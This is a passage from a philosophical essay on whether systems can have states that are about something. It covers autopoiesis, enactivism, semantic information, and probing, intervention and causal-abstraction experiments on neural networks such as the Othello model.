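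The reply is that an interpretant can lie in the system's own activity. The robot that keeps score needs no observer. In a building that everyone has left, the lamp still comes on, R still goes to 1, and the robot stops driving after 41 collisions. The light was the same throughout, and the robot stopped because driving no longer led to a way through. It therefore makes more sense to say that the robot was treating R as a sign of a way through than as a sign of light.

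This answers part of the worry, since an interpretant doesn't have to be an observer's thought. But the robot stopped only because its designer had decided to deduct points for collisions. With the opposite rule, it would have learned to hit the bricks, and hitting them would have counted as success. The robot can therefore interpret the sign without an observer, but the standard by which its interpretation is right or wrong still comes from its designer.

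In *Incomplete Nature* (2011), Deacon tries to explain how such a standard could arise without a designer. He calls anything that is about or for something absent "ententional", a term that covers functions and purposes as well as thoughts. His simplest model is an imaginary molecular system called an autogen. Some of its molecules speed up one another's production, and a by-product of these reactions forms a shell around them. If the shell breaks where there are raw materials, the reactions start again and produce a new shell.

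If molecules of the raw material stick to the shell and weaken it, the shell will tend to break where raw materials are plentiful, which is where the system can rebuild itself. Deacon sees this as a very simple form of interpretation. The molecules on the shell indicate suitable surroundings, and the breaking of the shell is the response. If similar but useless molecules stick to the shell instead, it may break in the wrong place and its contents will drift apart, in which case the response has failed by a standard that nobody assigned.

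A single autogen would do no better on Peirce's test than the robot with fixed wiring, since the autogen's shell breaks whether or not rebuilding is possible. A population of autogens might change over time, as those with misleading shells disappeared. But even a single autogen differs from the robot, because its response helps to produce the autogen itself. The corridor robot drives through a doorway, but it would be just as intact if it had stayed where it was.

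## Autopoiesis and meaning for a system that maintains itself

A living cell constantly makes itself. Its chemical reactions produce enzymes and fats. The enzymes keep the reactions going, and the fats form a membrane that holds the enzymes together. If the reactions stop for long, the cell falls apart. Some theorists trace meaning to this need to maintain itself, because it makes some surroundings good for the cell and others bad, whatever anyone thinks of them.

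The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "to produce". *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn regenerate the network and form the boundary that makes it a distinct thing. A cell, for example, replaces its parts and keeps only the relations between them. A running car isn't autopoietic, because nothing that happens in it makes car parts. Neither is a crystal, which lasts because its parts stay where they are.

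Maturana and Varela claim that any physical system organised like this is alive, whatever it is made of. They add that people could build one, and might already have done so without noticing. The corridor robot doesn't qualify, because somebody else made its register, motor and casing.

### A theory without inner representations

The theory began with the claim that brains do not contain representations, which is surprising given how later writers used it. In 1959, Maturana co-wrote a well-known paper on the frog's eye that described retinal cells as detectors of features in the world. In the 1960s he tried to explain colour vision the same way and failed. Very different mixtures of light can look the same colour, so he couldn't account for the colours people see by starting from the light. He did better when he compared the activity of the retina with the colours people reported.

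In *Cognition*, Maturana (1978) concluded that we should treat the nervous system as operationally closed, meaning that every change in its neurons' activity leads only to further changes in their activity. Outside events can disturb the network, but its own structure determines how it responds. The loop also runs through the world, because moving a muscle changes what reaches the senses. Maturana held that the environment enters the operation of the nervous system only as part of this loop. On his account, an observer sees inputs and outputs because they are standing at one point in the loop, between the muscles and the senses. Someone small enough to stand between two neurons would see inputs and outputs there too.

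A cell that is closed in this sense still takes in food, and an organism can still fit its surroundings. Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, explains this fit by structural coupling. A system that can change its structure repeatedly meets the same kinds of disturbance, and it either changes in ways that let it carry on or disintegrates. The struts inside a bone, for example, come to lie along the lines of stress because the body tends to reabsorb the ones that bear no load. Although the struts match the loads, nobody would say that they describe them.

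Maturana compares the nervous system to a pilot who lands in fog by instruments alone. The pilot's family congratulate him on the landing, and he is puzzled, because all he did was keep some readings in a certain sequence. The landing exists for the people who can see both the plane and the ground. Similarly, Maturana and Varela say that an observer can compare an organism's internal changes with their causes and say that the changes represent the causes, but this comparison plays no part in how the organism works. They say the same about purposes and functions.

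This resembles Searle's claim that the contents of a computer's states are relative to an observer, except that Searle exempted brains. Anyone who uses the original theory to argue that machines lack inner representations must accept the same conclusion about people.

The argument from closure doesn't show, though, that none of a network's states is about anything. It shows only that we can explain what the network does next without mentioning doors or flies, which was already true of the robot's circuit. Maturana is also less absolute in an earlier essay, which opens the same book as his work with Varela. There he allows that neural states can be said to represent relations at the sensory surfaces, though not an independent world. He also says that a nervous system can sometimes distinguish internally generated activity from externally caused activity by what follows when the organism acts.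 Bickhard's account of errors that a system can itself detect requires little more than that.

### From staying alive to making sense

Varela came to think that the theory could contribute to a positive account of meaning. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which he wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, introduced the term "enactive" for the view that cognition consists in an organism's activity in its surroundings, not in building an inner model of them. Varela's standard example was a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Sugar has its chemical properties whether or not there are any bacteria, but it is *food* only for something that can live on it. When an organism treats its surroundings as good or bad for it, enactivists call this activity "sense-making".

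In the 1970s, Maturana and Varela held, as part of their original theory, that purposes exist only in an observer's description. Varela reversed this view in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, arguing that organisms really do have purposes because they have to keep acting to stay in existence.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo points out a gap in the argument. A system either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so the definition of autopoiesis doesn't explain what it would mean for things to go slightly badly for the system. It could keep producing itself until the moment it collapsed, without ever responding to the approaching danger. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, which is the capacity to distinguish changes that lead toward the limits of survival from those that lead away, and to act on the difference.

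A bacterium that changes direction more often when sugar is getting scarcer looks adaptive in this sense. But some bacteria swim toward chemicals that resemble their food but that they can't use. We could say that such a bacterium has made a mistake, or only that its response no longer benefits it. The enactive account clearly supports the second description, but it is less clear whether it supports the first.

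### Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure

"Mattering to a system" is vague, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to measure it in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information as the part of the correlation between a system and its environment that helps the system keep existing. To find it, they compare what actually happens to the system with what would happen if the correlation were scrambled beforehand and everything else were left alone.

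First they need a measure of how well the system is surviving. They use

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x after some chosen time. This is the entropy of the system's state with the sign reversed, so V is high when the state is confined to a few possibilities. The reason for choosing it is that only a tiny fraction of the ways of arranging a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium. A bacterium that could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is then

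ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random patch of forest, more of them would die within a year, so the correlation between their memories and the forest is valuable. Swapping rocks between fields would make almost no difference to how many were still rocks a year later. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would also continue much as before, although unlike a rock it needs a constant supply of energy.

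Now put the robot's charger behind the door. As a simplification, let its viability be the chance of reaching the charger on a visit, and start the clock just after the light has set R. With R intact, the robot gets through on 45 of the 100 visits. If we scramble R, so that it is still 1 on half the visits but regardless of the door, the robot drives on only half of the 50 visits when the door is open and gets through on 25. The correlation is worth 20 visits in 100. Two other ways of wiring the motor give different results:

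| Wiring | Reaches charger, R intact | Reaches charger, R scrambled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives when R = 1 | 45 | 25 | +20 |
| Drives when R = 0 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Always drives | 50 | 50 | 0 |

R correlates with the door equally well in all three robots, but only the first benefits from the correlation. The robot that always drives reaches the charger most often, because hitting a closed door does the robot no harm in this example. So a positive value shows only that R's correlation helps the robot as it is currently wired, not that the robot is well designed.

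This stand-in isn't Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main measure, which uses entropy, and the two can give different answers. Suppose we record only whether the first robot ends up charged or flat. With R intact, it has a 45% chance of ending up charged, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. With R scrambled, the chance falls to 25% and the entropy to 0.81 bits. By the entropy measure, scrambling R would make the robot *more* viable, because we could predict more confidently that it would end up flat.

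Kolchinsky and Wolpert deal with this by also counting the variety inside each outcome. If a flat robot could end up in any of 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and a charged robot in only one, the entropies would be about 6.5 and 8.3 bits, and R would be 1.8 bits. Counting this variety suits a dead bacterium, which can decay in countless ways, better than it suits a robot with a flat battery. They also mention an alternative measure, the probability of staying within a chosen set of viable states. The robot's success rate is a measure of this kind.

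### Why the door counts for more than the light

ΔV measures how much a correlation helps, but not which part of it helps. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore scramble only some of it. They group states of the environment together, remove the system's information about differences within each group, and look for the grouping that leaves viability unchanged while keeping the least information.

In their simulation, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one has food, which is 2.32 bits of information. It can eat straight away if the food is where it stands or one place to either side, so confusing those three places does it no harm. Only 1.37 of those bits are therefore semantic.

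We can do the same for the robot. The environment has four relevant states, because the door is open or closed and the corridor is lit or dark. R carries one bit about them because it follows the light exactly. Suppose we instead make R equal 1 on a random 90% of visits when the door is open and a random 10% when it is closed, regardless of the light. The robot still reaches the charger 45 times in 100, but R now carries only 0.53 bits. No other grouping of the four states keeps the success rate at 45% with less information.

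Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a state's content as the probabilities it gives for the environment after this kind of scrambling. For R = 1, the content is a 90% probability that the door is open. The light contributes little to this content, because it matters to the robot only as a sign of the door. This improves on the earlier measures of correlation, which gave more weight to the light because R tracks it more closely. The result is close to what Millikan would say, but it requires no history, so Swampman's brain states would have content as soon as his survival depended on them.

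The method can't separate conditions that always occur together, such as "the door is open" and "there is a way to the charger". It also leaves the scientist to decide where the system ends, how long to wait and what counts as viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, but reply that continued existence is less arbitrary than other goals because a system needs it to achieve almost anything else. They suggest choosing the boundaries and timescales that maximize semantic information.

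That reply is fair for a bacterium, but it is less clear that "charged" is the right choice for the robot. A robot with a flat battery is still a robot, and one that never leaves the corridor may well last longer than one that keeps driving into doors. We picked the charger because a charged robot is useful to us.

### Good for the robot, or true?

Even if R matters to the robot, it doesn't follow that R = 1 can be true or false. Warmth matters to a bacterium, but it doesn't represent anything. Benefit and truth also don't always occur together. A short circuit might set R to 1 in a dark corridor while the door happened to be open, and the robot would reach its charger by luck. Or R might be right about the door, but the robot might drive through it and fall down a flight of stairs.

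Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation occurs when information has negative value, as in a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away. The robot that drives when R = 0 is like this mutant. But its register correlates with the door being open exactly as much as before, and by their own definition R = 1 has the same content as in the original robot. It seems more natural to say that the information is fine and the robot uses it badly.

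The original robot has the opposite problem. Its information has positive value overall, so the total doesn't mark the five visits with a lamp behind a closed door as errors. They also define a measure for individual cases, which is about −2.3 bits when R = 1 and the door is closed and +0.85 bits when it is open. The negative score picks out the right visits, but it means only that the two conditions occur together less often than chance would predict. Smoke without a fire could also get a negative score, even though smoke can't be false.

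Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise this kind of objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that a state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be true or accurate, and that no amount of correlation supplies such conditions. They call this the hard problem of content. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they grant that evolution can direct a frog at flies, but they deny that the frog therefore represents anything *as* a fly. On their view, content arose only when people developed shared practices, above all language, in which they could hold one another to standards of correctness. Though enactivists themselves, they want other enactivists to stop saying that bacteria interpret their surroundings, because "interpret" implies content.

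Thompson and others can accept much of this, because they never meant sense-making to consist in having true or false contents. If they're right, intentionality doesn't require representation. A bacterium could be directed at sugar without anyone interpreting it that way, even if none of its states were correct or incorrect about the sugar. This position is consistent, but it can't be used to show that R represents the door.

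Marcin Miłkowski rejects the objection itself in *The Hard Problem of Content: Solved (Long Ago)* (2015). He argues that theories of function and of detectable error already explain how a state can be correct or incorrect. Hutto and Myin answer that a function determines only whether a response has succeeded, not what a state represents.

I think they are right that being good for a system is different from being true, but wrong that content requires language. When the food-hiding bird's memory directs it to food that another bird has taken, it finds nothing and searches somewhere else. It is hard to see what a conversation with other birds would add. If social correction can create a standard of accuracy, we need a reason why finding an empty hiding place can't.

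But the bird has more than metabolism. Its need for food makes success and failure matter to the bird itself, and its memory stands in for something out of sight and can fail to match it. The bacterium certainly has such a need, but it is doubtful whether it has anything like such a memory. The robot with the bumper and the stored result can detect a mismatch but has nothing to lose by it.

### What would an artificial system need?

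Giving a machine something to lose may be difficult, because on one reading of autopoiesis it would require something very like chemistry. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue against interpreting the theory in the terms of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described machines as fixed parts that change from one state to another. In a living system, the parts themselves are replaced as processes transform molecules into other molecules. Some of these molecules take part in the same processes, and the whole system is unstable unless this continues. Bich and Arnellos conclude that autopoiesis can exist only where components can be transformed and produced as molecules can.

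This allows autopoiesis in systems that aren't carbon-based, but it excludes the robot, however well the robot manages its battery. When R goes from 0 to 1, the register changes state but remains the same register. A program that copies and repairs its own files is a more interesting case, but the machine that runs it makes none of its own parts.

However, Bich and Arnellos are explaining what autopoiesis requires, which leaves open whether meaning requires as much. Suppose the robot stores its learned link from R to the motor in a memory chip that is erased when the power fails. The link makes the robot drive through the open door to the charger, and charging preserves the link. If R stopped tracking the door, the battery would eventually run down and the link would be lost. If the robot also checks its battery and tries the door more often as the charge falls, it has a simple form of what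 Di Paolo calls adaptivity, although it produces none of its components.

An engineer designed this arrangement, but once it exists, the link's survival depends on the door whether or not anyone cares. That looks to me like a small stake of the relevant kind. Those who insist on molecular production can object that the link is not a self, and that the casing and motor would survive its loss. Both points are true and are a good reason not to call the robot alive, but I don't see them as a reason to deny that the link has a stake.

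van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, doesn't require any particular chemistry, but he does require reproduction. He starts with an organism's fitness, which he defines as its expected rate of reproduction at a given moment. He proposes that organisms also contain an internal estimate of this rate, spread across many processes in the body. The estimate controls how much the organism changes itself at random. When the estimate is high, the organism changes little. When it is low, it changes a lot, because carrying on as before would probably be fatal anyway.

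Most random changes are harmful, so the strategy works on average only because the few organisms that improve can multiply exponentially. According to van Hateren, the estimate is about the organism's real fitness, and all other aboutness derives from this. For example, an internal factor that lowers the estimate when predators are near is about danger. His account allows for error, since the estimate may leave out something important or include something irrelevant.

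Van Hateren argues that the estimate is *about* fitness, and not just correlated with it, because lineages whose estimates stopped tracking their fitness would have died out. That is a good answer, but it appeals to natural selection, so the theory seems to be a form of teleosemantics with an unusual mechanism added. It also makes reproduction central, whereas Maturana and Varela treat it as secondary, because something has to exist before it can reproduce. A mule can't reproduce, but if any animal has states that are about food, a mule does. Van Hateren could say that the mule inherited its estimate from ancestors that did reproduce, but this again makes the content depend on history.

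Van Hateren is pessimistic about machines for a practical reason. If an engineer breeds whichever robots move fastest, the robots contain no estimate of their own fitness, and he says their symbols remain "parasitic" on human ones. The engineer could instead give each robot an internal estimate of its speed and make it vary its design when the estimate is low. But he thinks the aboutness is lost if speed has little to do with how well the robots reproduce, because the estimate won't match their fitness. If the robots could also reproduce by themselves and alter their own estimates, natural selection would gradually replace the engineer's goal with reproduction. Such robots would meet his conditions, but they would also compete with people for resources and occasionally multiply like a plague, so he thinks there are compelling reasons not to build them.

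### Language models

Enactivists who write about language models mostly conclude that nothing is at stake for the models. In *Transforming Agency*, first circulated in 2024, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be an individual produced by its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the one that modulates its relation with its environment. They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and meets the third only in part. They still consider the models more than mere tools, and describe them as automata that can converse.

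Bishop and Nasuto's view that consciousness requires metabolism would exclude language models too. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like living things. His argument concerns experience, so it bears on aboutness only if aboutness requires experience.

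We can also apply Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test to a language model. If the system is a file of weights on a disk, it resembles a rock, because scrambling the correlations between the weights and the world wouldn't make the file decay any sooner. If the system is the model in use, scrambling them would ruin its answers and the company would withdraw it, so the information does help keep it running. But it helps only because people keep the servers on to get accurate answers.

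Farm animals also survive because people want something from them, and we don't conclude that a sheep's fear of wolves belongs to the farmer. But a sheep digests its own food, heals its own wounds, and would try to go on living if the farmer left. A language model does nothing comparable between requests. A model that ran as an agent, earned money and paid for its own computing would be closer to the robot with the memory chip, since failing to keep track of the world could shut it down. It would satisfy an account that requires only self-maintenance, but not Bich and Arnellos's account, because it would buy its parts instead of making them.

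## Whether experiments fix what a neural network's states stand for

Even if a language model had something at stake, we still wouldn't know what any particular state inside it is about. A state in the middle of a network correlates with many things, including the words that led to it, the things those words describe and the words that come next. Some people think only an observer's choice can settle which of these the state stands for, while others think a good enough experiment could. Networks are unusually easy to experiment on, because researchers can read and change any state.

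The neuroscientist Romain Brette raised the problem for brains in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). A nerve cell might fire more when a bar is closer to vertical, and also when the bar is brighter. An experimenter who shows an animal bars of a single brightness can work out their angle by counting the cell's spikes, and may say that the cell encodes the angle. Outside the laboratory, the same number of spikes could come from a dim vertical bar or a bright slanted one. Brette argues that such a "neural code" depends on details of the experiment that the spikes don't carry. The experimenter can infer the angle because she set the brightness, information that the rest of the animal's brain lacks.

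Other cells might respond to brightness alone, and the brain might combine their activity with the first cell's to recover the angle. But the experimenter would need more than her original correlation to show that it does.

### What a probe can find

Researchers look for correlations of this kind with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce). To find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, they run it on many sentences, record the activations for each word, and label the words by hand. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations and test it on new sentences.

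If the probe succeeds, the activations correlate with the property, but the network may not use the correlation. The probe's success may also be due largely to its own training, since a powerful classifier can learn almost any labelling if the activations let it tell the words apart.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success might come from the probe. They studied ELMo, a language network from 2018. For each real task they made a control task with the same words and the same possible answers, but with a random rule for each word. In the control for parts of speech, for example, "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

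| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, probe with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, probe with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence, probe with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, while the other probes have an extra layer. The largest probe learned randomly assigned parts of speech almost as well as real ones. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better with random rules than with English grammar.

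Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network seems to represent something. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Neither score shows which layer the network relies on.

Others have criticised the control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in a control task, so the control lacks an important difficulty of the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights, so the score depends on the network as well as the probe. Control tasks are still used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*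 (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means that a simple classifier can read the property off, but too strong if it means that the state stands for the property, because a selective probe still finds only a correlation.

### The Othello board

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers intervene by changing the state and seeing what happens to the output. If we force R to 1 in a dark corridor, the robot drives, so R affects driving.

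The best-known experiment of this kind on a language model used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A disc can change colour many times, so remembering who placed it is not enough to know its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The model received each game as a list of moves, each written as one of 60 tokens, and learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a new model without any of the games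 that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02% on test games that included them.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rate in any layer was as follows:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on games between expert players | 23.6% | 9.4% |
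| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did much better than the linear one on the trained networks but hardly better on the untrained network. Its success therefore depended on something training had added.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues took a game in progress and chose one square, such as E6. If the probe read it as white, they gradually adjusted the network's activations until the probe read it as black. They had to repeat the change in later layers, because those layers also drew on unaltered activations from earlier in the game and could otherwise restore the disc's original colour.

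They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible positions are especially good evidence because the network can't have memorised which moves follow them.

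Later work changed what researchers thought the states stood for. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that a linear probe does work well if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once we describe the discs as "mine" and "yours".

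An experiment could test the two descriptions, so the choice between them in this case isn't a matter of preference. Suppose we copy the network's state for one disc from a moment when it is black's turn to a moment when it is white's turn. If the state means "black", the later layers should still treat the disc as black. If it means "mine", they should treat the disc as white.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) revisits these experiments and takes them as further support for the view that language models can learn the structure of a game. It defines a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure. But more than one mapping may do that. If we turn an Othello board through 180 degrees, A4 becomes H5, the starting position looks the same, and every legal game is still legal. The network receives the move that people write as A4 only as the fourth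 token in its vocabulary. If we renamed every square in the transcripts, the probe's labels and the predictions to match the turned board, every experiment would give the same results.

So the interventions can show that one state concerns a square next to another, but not that it concerns A4 rather than H5, because that depends on how people write down the moves. The random games also never took place on a real board, so the network's states correlated with what the discs would have been if somebody had played those moves, not with any physical discs.

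### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) offers a more systematic way to judge such results. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses this information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. Each criterion calls for a different experiment:

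| Criterion | Experiment | Result for Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe to read the property | As few as 1.7% errors |
| Use | Change or remove the information and see whether the task suffers | Predicted moves change |
| Misrepresentation | Give the state a false value and look for the mistake it should cause | Predictions fit the altered board, not the actual game |

The last experiment is the most demanding. Damage to a network can ruin its performance for reasons unrelated to what the damaged part represented. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar contrast about frogs. A stroke might stop a frog from catching prey, but that wouldn't show what the damaged cells represented. If stimulating particular cells made the frog snap at a worm that wasn't there, that would be much better evidence that those cells represented prey.

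*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a circuit that compares pairs of faces. If part of the circuit treats two different expressions as the same and the circuit then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents the faces.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success, so misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain failure and needn't be a criterion. The beaver's splash, which may usually be a false alarm, is an example. But something can meet the first two criteria without being a representation. The water level in a cistern carries information about how much water has come in, and a float uses this information to close the valve, but the level can't misrepresent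 the amount. The third criterion is worth keeping because it excludes such cases, whether or not it helps to explain failure.

This criterion also brings back the choice of content. Suppose we force R to 1 while the corridor is dark and the door is open, and the robot drives out. If R = 1 means "light", we made the register wrong and the robot was lucky, but if it means "open door", we made the register right. The experiment gives the same result on both readings, so we have to know what R stands for before we can say whether we planted an error.

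### What different fields mean by "representation"

Some disagreements about networks arise because researchers use the word "representation" differently. Baker and colleagues distinguish three uses. In the weakest, which is common in machine learning, a state represents anything it carries information about. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

Under the second standard, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. The signals that leave the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them a good deal before the object's identity is easy to read. Neuroscientists often use linear decoders, which work like linear probes, to test whether information has reached a usable form. Under the third standard, which is more common in philosophy, the system must actually use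 the state. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have increasingly adopted this standard too.

Baker and colleagues don't rank these uses, since each suits different research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which notion they had in mind and which they relied on in print. Some said they relied on a weaker notion in print than the one they had in mind, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the suspicion that a paper reporting a correlation often encourages readers to draw a stronger conclusion.

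They also ask whether the user of a representation is the whole animal, one part of its brain or an outsider. For example, engineers could use the electrical pattern of someone's brain as a password, regardless of what the pattern does for that person. Brette complains that neuroscientists find states that are useful to an outsider and then write as if they were useful to the brain.

Researchers can establish that an animal uses a state and still disagree about what the state represents, as they do about the frog's prey signal. Baker and colleagues conclude that claims about content depend on assumptions about the system's goals, even when those claims rest on interventions. They add that people who treat "original" representation as the mark of a mind seem to need something beyond all three notions.

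### Fitting the wrong algorithm to a network

The most serious evidence against relying on interventions concerns the way researchers match a network's states to the things they are supposed to represent. A method called causal abstraction asks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher:

1. writes down an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as "check whether the first two items are the same";
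2. finds a map that picks out the part of the network's state that is supposed to hold the result of this step;
3. runs the network on one input, but replaces that part with the value it has for another input;
4. checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of replacements that pass this check. Whether a high score shows that the network carries out the algorithm depends on which maps we allow.

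A version of the corridor robot with two registers shows why. L is 1 when there is light, D is 1 when there is a draught from the doorway, and the motor runs only when both are 1:

| L | D | Do L and D agree? | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Off |
| 0 | 1 | No | Off |
| 1 | 0 | No | Off |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | On |

The obvious algorithm is "drive if there is light and a draught". A stranger one is "check whether the two sensors agree, and drive if they do and there is light". It gives the same output in all four cases and also passes the intervention test. Suppose L is 1 and D is 0, so the sensors disagree. To change "disagree" to "agree" while keeping the light as it is, we have to set D to 1. The motor then starts, as the stranger algorithm predicts. Every other replacement works too, although no part of the robot checks whether its sensors agree, and the comparison is made only in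 our map between the robot's states and the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If we allow any map that can be reversed, we can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.
- No two inputs leave any layer in the same state.
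- For every output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that each state identifies the input completely, so the map can compute from it whatever the algorithm needs, as a lookup table could. The third means that there is always a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, but it holds even if the right transitions must also occur when somebody intervenes.

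An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested untrained networks too. In one task, the network reads that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and has to predict "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the networks works out the order of the names and then chooses the right one. With a powerful enough map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of the replacements. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task even with full training. Another task asks whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. There, the matching score for an untrained network was over 80%.

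The powerful maps didn't fit everything in practice. One algorithm for the second task stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the nonlinear ones were too small. More importantly, in the task with Juana and Kristi, a map that Sutter and colleagues fitted to one set of names did badly on another. A map that captured how the network handles names in general should work on both sets.

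### Restricting the maps

The natural response is to restrict the maps, most simply to linear ones. For the robot with two registers, this restriction excludes the strange algorithm. A single threshold on a weighted sum of L and D cannot separate "agree" from "disagree", because (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have to fall on one side and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the other.

Some evidence suggests that restricting the maps to linear ones picks out what a network has learned. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues studied, powerful maps gave near-perfect scores throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear restriction, but that they can't formally justify it. Linear maps sometimes scored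 higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Other researchers have found features that networks seem to encode nonlinearly.

If we choose linear maps only because they give sensible answers, an observer has again decided what counts, and the objection stands. A better reason to choose them is that each unit in the next layer of a network usually begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so a linear map can find what the next layer could pick up in one step. This reason answers Brette's complaint more directly because it concerns what is available to the rest of the system, not just to the experimenter. Baker and colleagues warn that linear maps match brains imperfectly, since a single cell can do more than add up its inputs and connects to only some of the other cells. Researchers would have to find out, for each system,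 what the parts that receive a state can do with it.

If only simple maps are allowed, the Othello experiments look like stronger evidence now than they did in 2022. The original interventions relied on a nonlinear probe, which leaves some doubt about how much the probe contributed. The later finding that a linear probe can read "mine" and "yours" removes much of this doubt. But restricting the maps doesn't rule out the reading on which the states represent a turned board, because renaming the squares makes the map no more complicated.

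### States that a model is ready to put into words

Every probe described so far needed a list of labels from the experimenter. A method from July 2026, the "Jacobian lens", relies more on the model's own later outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens finds the concepts that a model is ready to express by measuring how its internal activations affect its later outputs, averaged over many contexts. The averaging makes the result depend less on a single experimental set-up, and such dependence was part of Brette's worry.

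The method picks out a set of states that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe it as a reportable part of the activity in a band of intermediate layers. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes widely available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by likewise contrasting what people can describe and control with the processing that goes on unnoticed. In *The Model's Inner Stage*, Goltsev (2026) reports that removing the J-space destroyed the model's flexible reasoning but left it able to write fluently.

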